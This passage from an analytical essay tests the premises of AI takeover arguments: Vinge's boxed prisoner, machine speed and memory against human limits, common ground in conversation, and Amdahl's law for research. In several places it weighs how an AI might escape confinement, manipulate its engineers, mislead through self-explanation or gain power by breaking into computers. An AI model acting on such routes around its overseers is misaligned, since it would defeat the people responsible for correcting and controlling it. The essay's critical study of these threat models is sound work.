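People soon settled on short nicknames such as "the ice skater", and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. The two copies of GPT-5 became more accurate than the people, but their descriptions only shrank from 58 words to 56 and were mostly about geometry. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a nickname that the machine did not use.

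Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its messages. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and its human partners thought it was human 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of two people working together. GPT-5 could therefore pass as human more easily than it could make itself understood, and people may not notice when a conversation partner shares less of their understanding than they think.

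*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which partners could chat freely. A director described twelve baskets in order, and a matcher had to find them among sixteen. They did this for four rounds with the same baskets. Accuracy for pairs of people rose from 80 per cent to over 90, and one pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and then fell by about 15 points a round. The model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order. When two copies of GPT-5.2 worked together, accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 77.

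Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that the model showed no ability to build common ground seems too strong. They had set it to answer without reasoning so that the conversation would flow. When they allowed reasoning, pairs of copies of the model finished with scores of 92 to 100 per cent. The researchers did not count this as progress because the scores hadn't risen steadily, but those pairs had made at most one mistake in the first round and had little room to improve. The researchers ran each of these settings only once or twice, and never with a human partner, so it is unclear whether the model would still fail with people if it were allowed to reason more.

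They also paired different models. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50 per cent whichever of them directed. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the pair ended at 8 per cent, or one basket out of twelve. Each pairing played only one or two games, but the results suggest that trouble with common ground is not limited to conversations between people and machines. Jones and colleagues think partners may need to interpret things in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. If so, any two minds may struggle if they are different enough, and people and machines should have less trouble as machines learn to see things more as people do.

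Researchers have already had some success in training models to do this. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models practised picture games with simulated listeners and learned to prefer messages that were both successful and short. This training in effect penalised them for talking, which is the pressure that Lawrence thinks shaped human conversation. The models then communicated with people more accurately and in fewer words as the games went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on natural human conversations also made models better at forming conventions, even though they had not practised the test game, in which partners repeatedly refer to the same things.

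A large memory helps less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 had the whole history of the basket game available and still changed descriptions that worked. Over weeks or months, details can also be lost because software often compresses old conversations into notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) investigates whether common ground survives this compression. For instance, a note that a customer prefers evening flights may not record whether the customer agreed to that or the machine guessed it. The same paper cites earlier work in which models did less than people to establish understanding and tended to presume it. An assistant with this habit might remember everything a client wrote and still act on an agreement the client never made.

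### Concepts borrowed from people

Lawrence explains how people may have come to model one another, but a machine could acquire the ability differently. Language models learn by predicting text that leaves a great deal unsaid. Keeping track of what a character in a novel knows and wants helps a model predict what that character will say next. Training can therefore reward a model for forming something like the private pictures of other people that Lawrence describes, even if the machine could send gigabits per second.

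Lawrence partly accepts this objection. *Law and the Atomic Human* claims that a computer cannot understand the depth of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". However, a slide for a later talk on *The Atomic Human* notes that ambiguities shrink when a machine has had large-scale access to human culture. Lawrence calls such machines human-analogue machines. The story is no longer much use as a test, because so many people have explained it in print. Unfamiliar dialogue is a better test, and the stronger models do fairly well on it.

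A machine may also be limited by learning its concepts from people. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis proposed by one of them, Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by dealing with the physical world, and then put them into words. On this view, a machine that learns from the words can recombine the concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

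The thought experiment is persuasive that the model would have far to go, but no single person who knew only pre-Newtonian science could have got there either. People took more than two centuries and used new instruments and experiments. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier is real. They suggest that large groups of AI systems might exceed human abilities even if no single system did, and that machines might form new concepts by learning from interaction with the world.

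The barrier hardly matters for talking to people. To understand a voter or a bank manager, a machine needs the concepts that person uses, which it has inherited. The barrier does not refute the speed argument either. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if the barrier exists, machines might be superhuman only because of their speed and memory, which is almost exactly the kind of mind the speed argument assumes. The barrier is a greater problem for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires each machine to have better ideas than the last.

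### Steering people without understanding them

Lawrence still thinks machines can be dangerous, and *Living Together* is mainly a warning about systems that influence people without understanding them. A program that chooses advertisements or news articles does not represent its users as characters with motives. It records what they see and click, tries out variations on millions of them, and keeps whatever works. Lawrence calls this kind of intelligence System Zero, because it operates beneath both the fast, unconscious thinking that psychologists call System 1 and the slow, deliberate thinking they call System 2. It gives people what they want in the moment, which may not be what they would choose on reflection. Nobody planned this result, and the machine has no feelings or ambitions, but Lawrence thinks non-sentient machines like this are the ones to fear.

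This weakens the objection considerably. If a program with no grasp of human meaning can change what large numbers of people read, buy and believe, a lack of human communication doesn't keep machines from affecting people. That lack may even remove a safeguard. Lawrence thinks people keep some freedom of action because nobody else can see all their motives, and a machine with enough data can predict them anyway. Researchers have run many trials on the separate question of how far a machine can change someone's mind by talking.

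However, System Zero is a poor model for Vinge's prisoner. It learns from millions of small experiments, most of which fail without anyone minding. A machine that can talk only to a few engineers cannot experiment on that scale, and one clumsy attempt might make them suspicious. It would have to understand those engineers from a few exchanges, a skill Lawrence thinks people developed because they could say so little. A news feed can experiment on many readers, but it has no plan of its own, and whatever power it has over them belongs largely to the company that runs it.

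Lawrence's remedy is for engineers to make machines self-aware enough to explain their decisions in terms that people understand, so that people can again treat them as characters whose behaviour they can predict. That would make the machines easier to supervise. But a machine that can explain itself well has to know what its listener believes and which few words will change those beliefs, and it could use the same knowledge to mislead.

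## How fast machines think and how much they remember

Estimates of machine thinking speed range from roughly human pace to ten thousand times faster, and a model trained on much of the internet may retain nothing a user told it last week. Yet most people who argue about the conclusion take for granted premises 2 and 3, that the machine thinks faster than a person and remembers more.

### Ten thousand times faster

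In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares then allow for a machine needing 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing. At a billion switches a second, the ratio is

10⁹ / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000,

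so they conclude that modern hardware could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than people do.

The figure of 1,000 operations makes sense only if it counts steps in sequence, with as many transistors as necessary working at once in each step. If it counted individual switchings, 1,000 would not be enough for one multiplication, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors.

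On that reading, the allowance is fairly generous. A neuron receives signals from a thousand or more others. If it only multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results, a chip with a separate multiplier for each signal could do all the multiplications at once in about eight clock ticks. Adding a thousand results in pairs would take ten rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or about 80 more ticks, for a total of about 90.

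Real neurons do more than add. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex. Eight layers at 90 ticks each take 720 ticks, which is within the allowance of 1,000. But a chip with only one multiplier would use up all 1,000 ticks on the first thousand multiplications. The estimate therefore holds only for a machine with enough hardware to run all the parallel steps at once, for every neuron in the brain.

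### What the clock leaves out

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Ege Erdil, 2024) objects that nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 AI chip, fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest store and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Language models work mainly by matrix multiplication, which multiplies and adds large blocks of numbers. The smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

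A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen in order. One token therefore took

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

which is 50 tokens a second. The model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, because each choice depends on all the earlier ones. During those 20 milliseconds the chip's clock ticks 28 million times, while a fast neuron could fire twice.

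In a discussion below the post, Erdil estimated that 50 tokens are about 20 words and that a fast typist writes one word a second. At about 50 tokens a second, the models of early 2024 therefore already wrote some 20 times as fast as a person. Erdil still argued that they didn't think faster in any meaningful sense, because the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as many as Nvidia's H100 chip. That would be enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This shows that the brain has plenty of computing power, but no brain writes 1,000 tokens a second, and premise 2 is about the speed of thinking, not the computing power behind it.

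Writing speed is an imperfect measure too, since people think without typing. Counting steps gives another rough comparison. In one second, a model writing 50 tokens performs 10,000 matrix multiplications in sequence, while neurons go through about a hundred rounds of firing. If one multiplication counts as one round, the model is 100 times faster, which is more than the typing comparison suggests but much less than 10,000 times.

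A machine that thinks as well as a person won't necessarily think faster when it first appears. Another participant in the discussion claimed that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than people, but Erdil gave chess as a counterexample. Around 1997, a program on an ordinary computer could play like the best humans only if it had vastly more time than they did, and Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match Kasparov at normal speed.

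Erdil's figures don't rule out the book's number. If one H100 has about the computing power of a brain, 10,000 of them have enough to run a brain at 10,000 times normal speed, and large companies own more than that. Timing is the harder problem. A round of firing takes ten milliseconds in the brain, so at 10,000 times the speed it would have to take one microsecond. An A100 can't finish even its smallest matrix multiplication in that time. Newer chips come closer. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Groq 3 chips pass data to one another in 0.35 microseconds.

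In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips described a more extreme design, in which each of a model's 175 billion parameters has its own multiplier. It would need about as much silicon as 310,000 H100s and might run a million times as fast as a brain. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower machines that share their hardware earn more for the same money. The book's estimate is best read as a claim about what engineers could build, while Erdil described the machines people were using.

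### Speeds in late 2026

Nearly three years later, the standard service of a leading model still runs at about Erdil's 50 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in its profile *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second in late November 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 for Anthropic's model. Chips have improved a great deal since 2024, but developers seem to have used most of the gain for better models and more customers.

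Chips built for speed run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras, which is up to 14 times the standard speed. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported that Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

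Smaller models run even faster. The Groq 3 chips ran Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, at 3,431 tokens a second. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* describes a chip that runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, at about 17,000 tokens a second.

At Erdil's rate of 20 words to 50 tokens, the standard services write about 20 to 30 times as fast as a typist, the Ultrafast service 300 times and the Taalas chip nearly 7,000 times, not far short of the book's 10,000. But the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that doesn't think nearly as well as a person, so it meets premise 2 but not premise 1. Better models generally have more layers to work through in order and more parameters to read, which slows them down. Models anywhere near human ability therefore currently write tens or hundreds of times as fast as a typist.

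The specialised chips spend less time reading from memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. Ordinary AI chips keep the parameters in separate memory and fetch them each time. A Groq chip stores them on the chip, but it holds only half a gigabyte, so a 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 chips and a very large one needs more than a thousand. Taalas wires one model permanently into the silicon.

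Tom's Hardware also points out that the Groq test was not quite a fair comparison, because Artificial Analysis sent the Groq machine one request at a time, while the rival services it measured were also handling other customers' requests.

### One fast chain or many slower ones

Sharing a model among many customers raises its throughput but lowers its serial speed. Once a chip has fetched a parameter, it can use it for many requests before fetching the next, so a hundred requests handled together produce far more tokens in total than one handled alone, but each customer waits longer for theirs. The same hardware can therefore run one chain of thought quickly or many slowly, and the company that owns it usually makes more money by running many.

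Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. An earlier fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, at first produced over 100 tokens a second, compared with 40 for the standard service. SemiAnalysis, which writes about the chip industry, found that it later slowed to about 70. A machine's serial speed may therefore depend on how many other people are using the same hardware at the time.

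Running more copies of a model increases total output but doesn't speed up any single line of reasoning. A thousand copies of GPT-6 Astra would together write 45,000 tokens a second, but each would still take more than 18 minutes to write a 50,000-token line of reasoning.

Reading is much easier to speed up than writing. All the words of a document exist before the model starts, so chips can process them in parallel, but the model has to write its reply one token at a time. The two jobs suit different hardware. In December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a system in which Nvidia's chips read the prompt and Cerebras's write the answer, according to Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference*.

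### Thinking before answering

Tokens per second also overstate how quickly a model finishes a task, because many models write long reasoning before they answer. Users of GPT-6 Astra can choose how much effort it makes. Artificial Analysis found that its answer began after 3 seconds at the lowest setting and after 200 seconds at the highest, although the model wrote at almost the same speed throughout. In 200 seconds it can produce about 9,000 tokens of reasoning. If a 200-token answer follows, the user has received about one token per second of waiting, which is slower than a fast typist. The typist would also need time to think, but the wait removes most of the model's advantage in writing speed.

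Extra reasoning improves answers, but with diminishing returns. On Artificial Analysis's combined set of tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at its lowest effort setting, taking 3.1 minutes per task. At higher settings, it scored 55 in 8 minutes per task and 57 in 19.

A newer model can be both better and faster than an older one. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer as a person does, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes.

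Whether 40 minutes is quick depends on how long a person would need. The best way to compare them is to give people and machines the same work and the same deadline, as METR did in 2024 with seven research tasks in AI engineering. With two hours for each task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested ideas much faster than the people but gained less from each additional hour. Current models are far stronger, so people would presumably need much longer to catch up today, if they caught up at all. It is still risky to multiply a machine's speed by the length of a project, because a ratio measured over minutes may not hold for weeks.

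### Knowing a great deal and finding it

A language model's long-term memory is mostly in its parameters. In 2024 the computer scientists Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that, under favourable training, a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 250 gigabytes. Good estimated that everything a person learns in a lifetime comes to one gigabyte, so even if both figures are badly off, the model almost certainly stores more facts.

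Yorick Wilks, who spent his career getting computers to process language, argued in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that a very large memory might make a machine superintelligent only if the machine could index and retrieve the contents efficiently and reliably. Bostrom had suggested that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be at least weakly superintelligent if its makers added the contents of the Library of Congress. Wilks replied that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. In his view, it won largely because it could press the button without waiting for a signal to travel from brain to arm.

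Parallel hardware mostly raises throughput, so Wilks's view that engineers could always increase speed "with enough parallelism" is weaker than his point about memory. A machine can store a great deal of information and still take too long to find what it needs.

Language models don't look facts up in an index, and they can state a false claim as fluently as a true one. The AA-Omniscience test measures how reliable a model's knowledge is, including whether it declines questions it can't answer correctly. According to Tabbit's summary of the results, Claude Fable 5.1 tried to answer 93 per cent of the questions and answered 67 per cent of the total correctly, so it gave wrong or incomplete answers to about a quarter of them. People misremember things too, but a planner that can't tell when it is guessing will base some of its plans on unreliable information.

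### Fifteen hundred pages at once

Working memory has grown enormously. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists Llama 4 Scout at ten million. But a developer's stated limit is only how much text a model accepts, and the model may use that text badly.

There has been clear progress on this point. In one common test, a model must find a particular item among several similar ones hidden in a very long text. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports OpenAI's results for a version with eight hidden items. The model scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million. Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long texts. A machine can therefore meet Wilks's condition for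 texts of up to 1,500 pages, at least when it is told what to look for.

A lawyer reading a long contract may notice, without being asked about either, that a clause on page 900 undermines a promise on page 40. This takes more than retrieval, and a test of finding hidden items in a text doesn't measure it, even when the score is perfect.

### Notes in place of experience

When a task involves more text than the context window can hold, the software around the model, which programmers call a harness, has to select what to keep. It may summarize the earlier conversation, save notes to a file, or search a collection of documents and copy relevant passages into the window. The harness can affect how well the system performs the task as much as the model does.

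GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, when it ran with the test's default harness. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness, which preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next and compressed long conversations. Both runs used the same model, so much of the improvement must have come from its memory of earlier work. Willison adds that the better run also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, because the model could reuse that work.

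People's brains change as they work, but a deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra's training knowledge ends in April 2026, so it was already four months out of date when OpenAI released it that September. Until a developer trains it again, it can use new information only through its context window and its notes.

Notes substitute reasonably well for remembering facts but less well for acquiring skill. A violinist can't pass on ten years of practice by writing it down. Machines are somewhat better off, because an agent that has solved a problem can save a working program and run it next time without relearning anything. Developers can also train a model on what its users and agents have done and give the result to every copy, which no human profession can do with its members' experience. But training on new material can damage old abilities, and the developer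 decides when to do it. The Taalas chip, the fastest of the machines described here, is also among the slowest to learn, because anything beyond small adjustments to its model requires manufacturing new silicon, which takes about two months.

High speed makes the problem worse. A model writing 45 tokens a second fills a million-token window in about six hours. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 22 minutes. Vinge's prisoner had years of subjective time to plan an escape. At 300 times a typist's speed, a language model could write ten years' worth of nonstop typing in 12 days, but it would fill the window nearly 800 times. It would have only notes from the early years of its thinking, and a misleading note from the first year could distort its thinking in all the later years.

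Premise 3 therefore holds for how much a machine can store and how much it can consult at once. It is doubtful for learning from experience, which a mind would need most if it spent a long subjective time on one plan. In late 2026, machines and people compare roughly as follows.

| Measure | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed, one chain of thought | Leading models: about 20 to 300 words a second. Small models on special chips: up to about 7,000 | About 1 word a second for a fast typist |
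| Wait before an answer | 3 to 200 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, depending on effort | From under a second to days |
| Throughput | Grows with the number of chips | Grows with the number of people |
| Working memory | About 1,500 pages, with nearly perfect retrieval of hidden items | Four or five chunks, each tied to a lifetime's experience |
| Stored facts | Perhaps 250 gigabytes in a trillion parameters | About 1 gigabyte, by Good's estimate |
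| Learning from experience | Notes and saved programs until a developer retrains the model | Continuous |

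## What extra thinking time buys when the world is slow

A faster mind speeds up only the parts of a job that consist of thinking. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this point in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He used it to answer people who expected a machine cleverer than any person to transform the world within days. In one scenario he quoted, the machine takes a few hours to work out how to design proteins, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives the ingredients for self-assembling nanotechnology by courier.

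Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the answer isn't in it. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly returned to the subject in 2017 and again argued that an intelligence can't produce results without experiments and failures.

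He also doubted that simulation would remove the wait. A simulation runs faster than the thing it imitates only because it leaves something out, and people find out whether the omission matters by testing against the real thing, at its own pace. This is less of a problem in astronomy, where researchers can ignore the weather on Jupiter, compute a century of planetary motion in seconds, and get the orbits almost exactly right. A simulated cell has to leave out far more, and biologists often can't tell in advance which omissions are safe.

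Protein research has since provided evidence for both sides. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, where a laboratory might have needed months or years. But its ability to replace new experiments depended on learning from well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to Kelly's objection. If p is the share of the work that is thinking, and s is how much faster the thinking gets, then

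overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 | 100 |

A ten-year research programme that is half thinking would still take five years even if the thinking were instant. When thinking is 90 per cent of the work, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than people finishes only about 9 per cent more work in a given time than one that thinks 100 times faster. The dispute over exactly how fast machines think therefore hardly matters for work that involves much waiting.

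By the same formula, Yudkowsky's guess that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster implies that thinking is 98 per cent of their work. That seems high for people whose experiments can occupy computers for weeks, unless faster thinkers would also change how they experiment.

### Fewer and better experiments

A faster artificial mind with a larger memory, able to talk to people, would probably become more powerful than its creators. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. A better mind might need only ten experiments to learn what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

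Suppose exactly one of a thousand bottles is contaminated, and the test takes a week. Testing the bottles one after another could take 19 years. A tester can cut this to ten weeks by testing a mixture from half the bottles to learn which half contains the contaminated one, then halving that group again each week. A cleverer tester numbers the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures at once. The first contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one week, the ten results give the ten digits of the contaminated bottle's number, but more thinking can't make the test itself any faster.

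If better experiments cut the waiting by a factor e, the formula becomes

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p)/e + p/s).

With p = 0.5, s = 10,000 and e = 10, the speed-up is 20 instead of 2. Once thinking is very fast, nearly all further gains come from e, so Kelly's objection weakens as e grows. There is some reason to expect a larger e, because people often experiment when they could have thought harder. If an hour of a chemist's time costs more than a test, the chemist will run the test, but a machine with thinking time to spare would first work out whether the test was needed.

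*Think Twice* also argues that people are slow to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. The Assyrians had lenses some 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. These cases suggest that some discoveries needed only the idea. Still, such cases are easy to pick out in hindsight, and somebody had to try many combinations that didn't work. The essay's other example, the rapid progress in radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons during the Second World War, is weaker because governments achieved it largely with money, factories and many people.

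### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim about how little data a good enough mind could manage with is in *That Alien Message*, where Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. He allowed that it might still favor Newton's theory at that point, but added that it might guess Einstein's from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this on the forum LessWrong.

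titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach the machine a lot, including that there are objects, that they occupy three dimensions and that they can accelerate. After that the returns fall off quickly, and the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The frames show that the apple accelerates but not why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, for example. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. They do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

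The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even subtler. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and a webcam pointed at an apple doesn't record this. titotal had also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that made them contained neither theory.

Bayes' theorem shows where the disagreement lies. If G is general relativity, N is Newton's theory and D is the frames, then

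P(G | D)/P(N | D) = P(G)/P(N) × P(D | G)/P(D | N).

Both theories predict practically the same pixels, so the last factor is about 1 and the frames barely change the odds. The odds then depend on how plausible each theory was beforehand. In the approach Yudkowsky treats as ideal, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. If general relativity takes 20 more bits than Newton's theory, it starts out about a million times less likely. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that Einstein's equations are short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved space, and that a superintelligence could still consider a million-to-one hypothesis.

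Yudkowsky's claim, read literally, requires only the second of these answers, and it may well be true. But the list would also contain an enormous number of wrong theories that fit the observations of the apple equally well, so the machine would have no grounds for acting on the right one.

The history of general relativity offers evidence for both sides. Einstein took about ten years to get there from special relativity. A mind of the same ability that thought 10,000 times as fast could have done ten years' thinking in about nine hours. One of the facts his theory explained, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, had been known since 1859, so data can go unexplained for decades because nobody has had the right idea. But astronomers first had to collect a long record of precise observations of Mercury. And after Einstein finished the theory in 1915, they had to wait until the eclipse of May 1919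 to measure how the Sun bends starlight.

### What another doubling is worth

Even where no experiment is necessary, thinking for twice as long doesn't make an answer twice as good. Chess programmers have measured the effect by having an engine play a copy of itself that gets double the time. They express the result in Elo rating points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. Doubling the time can add more than 100 points at very short time limits but adds roughly 50 at longer ones. The gain keeps shrinking as the limits increase, partly because very strong players draw more of their games.

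Ten thousand times the thinking time is about 13 doublings. If each doubling were worth 50 Elo points, the engine with more time would score 98 per cent against an otherwise identical opponent. Small improvements can therefore add up to an overwhelming advantage in a contest, even with diminishing returns.

Language models show a similar pattern. The accuracy of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 (2024), on a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing spent on thinking doubled. But on Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra's gain per doubling shrank from about 9 points at low effort to less than 2 by the time the model spent 19 minutes on a task. This doesn't establish a general limit on what thinking can do, because the remaining questions may have required knowledge the model lacked, or some of them may have been faulty.

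If ability grows with the logarithm of thinking time, the gain from each doubling of that time matters more than the speed ratio. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, which is 20 doublings. Bostrom's fast mind has a hundredth of that speed but still gets 13. Vinge's dog would gain almost nothing from each doubling. A model that has nearly stopped improving after 19 minutes would also gain little from ten subjective years in a cell. People keep improving over ten years, but largely because they read, try things and hear from others. The prisoner gets new information through its data link only as fast as the masters send it.

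### Where checking is quick

Fast thinking produces results most directly when a machine can find out at once whether it is right. Formal verification, for example, means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and having a small, trusted program check the proof. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

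Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this, because the checker would reject any invalid proof and the model could try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. No person has to read the proofs. The journalist Tom Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, put their length at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, which is seven times as many as for seL4.

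The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's achievement. The seL4 team proved that the code does what its full specification requires, whereas some of the new proofs show only that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Even so, one project covered 123 libraries in a field where a single system had taken a team years.

Mathematics has had a similar speed-up. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task mathematicians had expected to take several years. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, several dozen agents produced 6 billion tokens in the process. One agent writing 50 tokens a second would have needed nearly four years to produce that many, so much of the gain came from agents working in parallel. They could share the work because it broke up into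 29,500 intermediate theorems, and they had Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof to follow.

Speeding up one stage of a job doesn't help much if the next stage is slow. Anthropic used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for security flaws, and it found 23,019 possible ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and maintainers had put 97 fixes in place. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* (2026) reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The model also misjudged how serious many flaws were, because seriousness depends on how people set up the software, which is hard to tell from the code.

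But an attacker doesn't have to wait for maintainers. The same Help Net Security account describes how Anthropic turned a known flaw in Linux into full control of a computer in under a day, for less than $2,000. If a machine tried to gain power by breaking into computers, slow institutions would delay the people defending against it more than they delayed the machine. Kelly's objection is about how fast a machine could make discoveries, and some routes to power don't require new discoveries.

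### Where the world has to answer

In medicine, a large part of the waiting is unavoidable. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, and more than five years from there to Phase 3. If approval comes on schedule, the whole process will have taken between ten and eleven years. Eliminating the first 18 months would have sped it up by a factor of less than 1.2. Faster thinking alone would have gained less, because not all of that time was spent thinking.

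Doctors need to watch patients for long enough to see whether their lungs get worse, and greater intelligence can't shorten that wait much. But companies also wait for money, volunteers and regulators. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. It was authorised so quickly because governments paid to overlap stages that are normally done one after another. Institutions can therefore move much faster when people want them to, but a machine that needed them to hurry would have to get those people to agree.

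Forecasters learn whether they were right only when the event happens. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the writer a week, which is 80 times as fast if the week is 40 hours. Yet in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which compared bots with professionals on Metaculus, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The professionals statistically tied with a team of the ten best bots. Using more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

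Other results are slightly better for the machines. An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) puts the best models level with the best human forecasters. None of these results shows machines leading in accuracy by as much as they lead in speed. They may still think less well per hour, or more thinking about the same public information may soon stop helping.

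Developers can test a forecasting model on past events instead of waiting for new ones. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) explains, they can give the model only the information available before some past date, ask it about what happened later, and see at once how a change in its instructions affects the result. A person who remembers what happened can't practise this way, and the method works for a model only if it hasn't already learned the outcomes in training.

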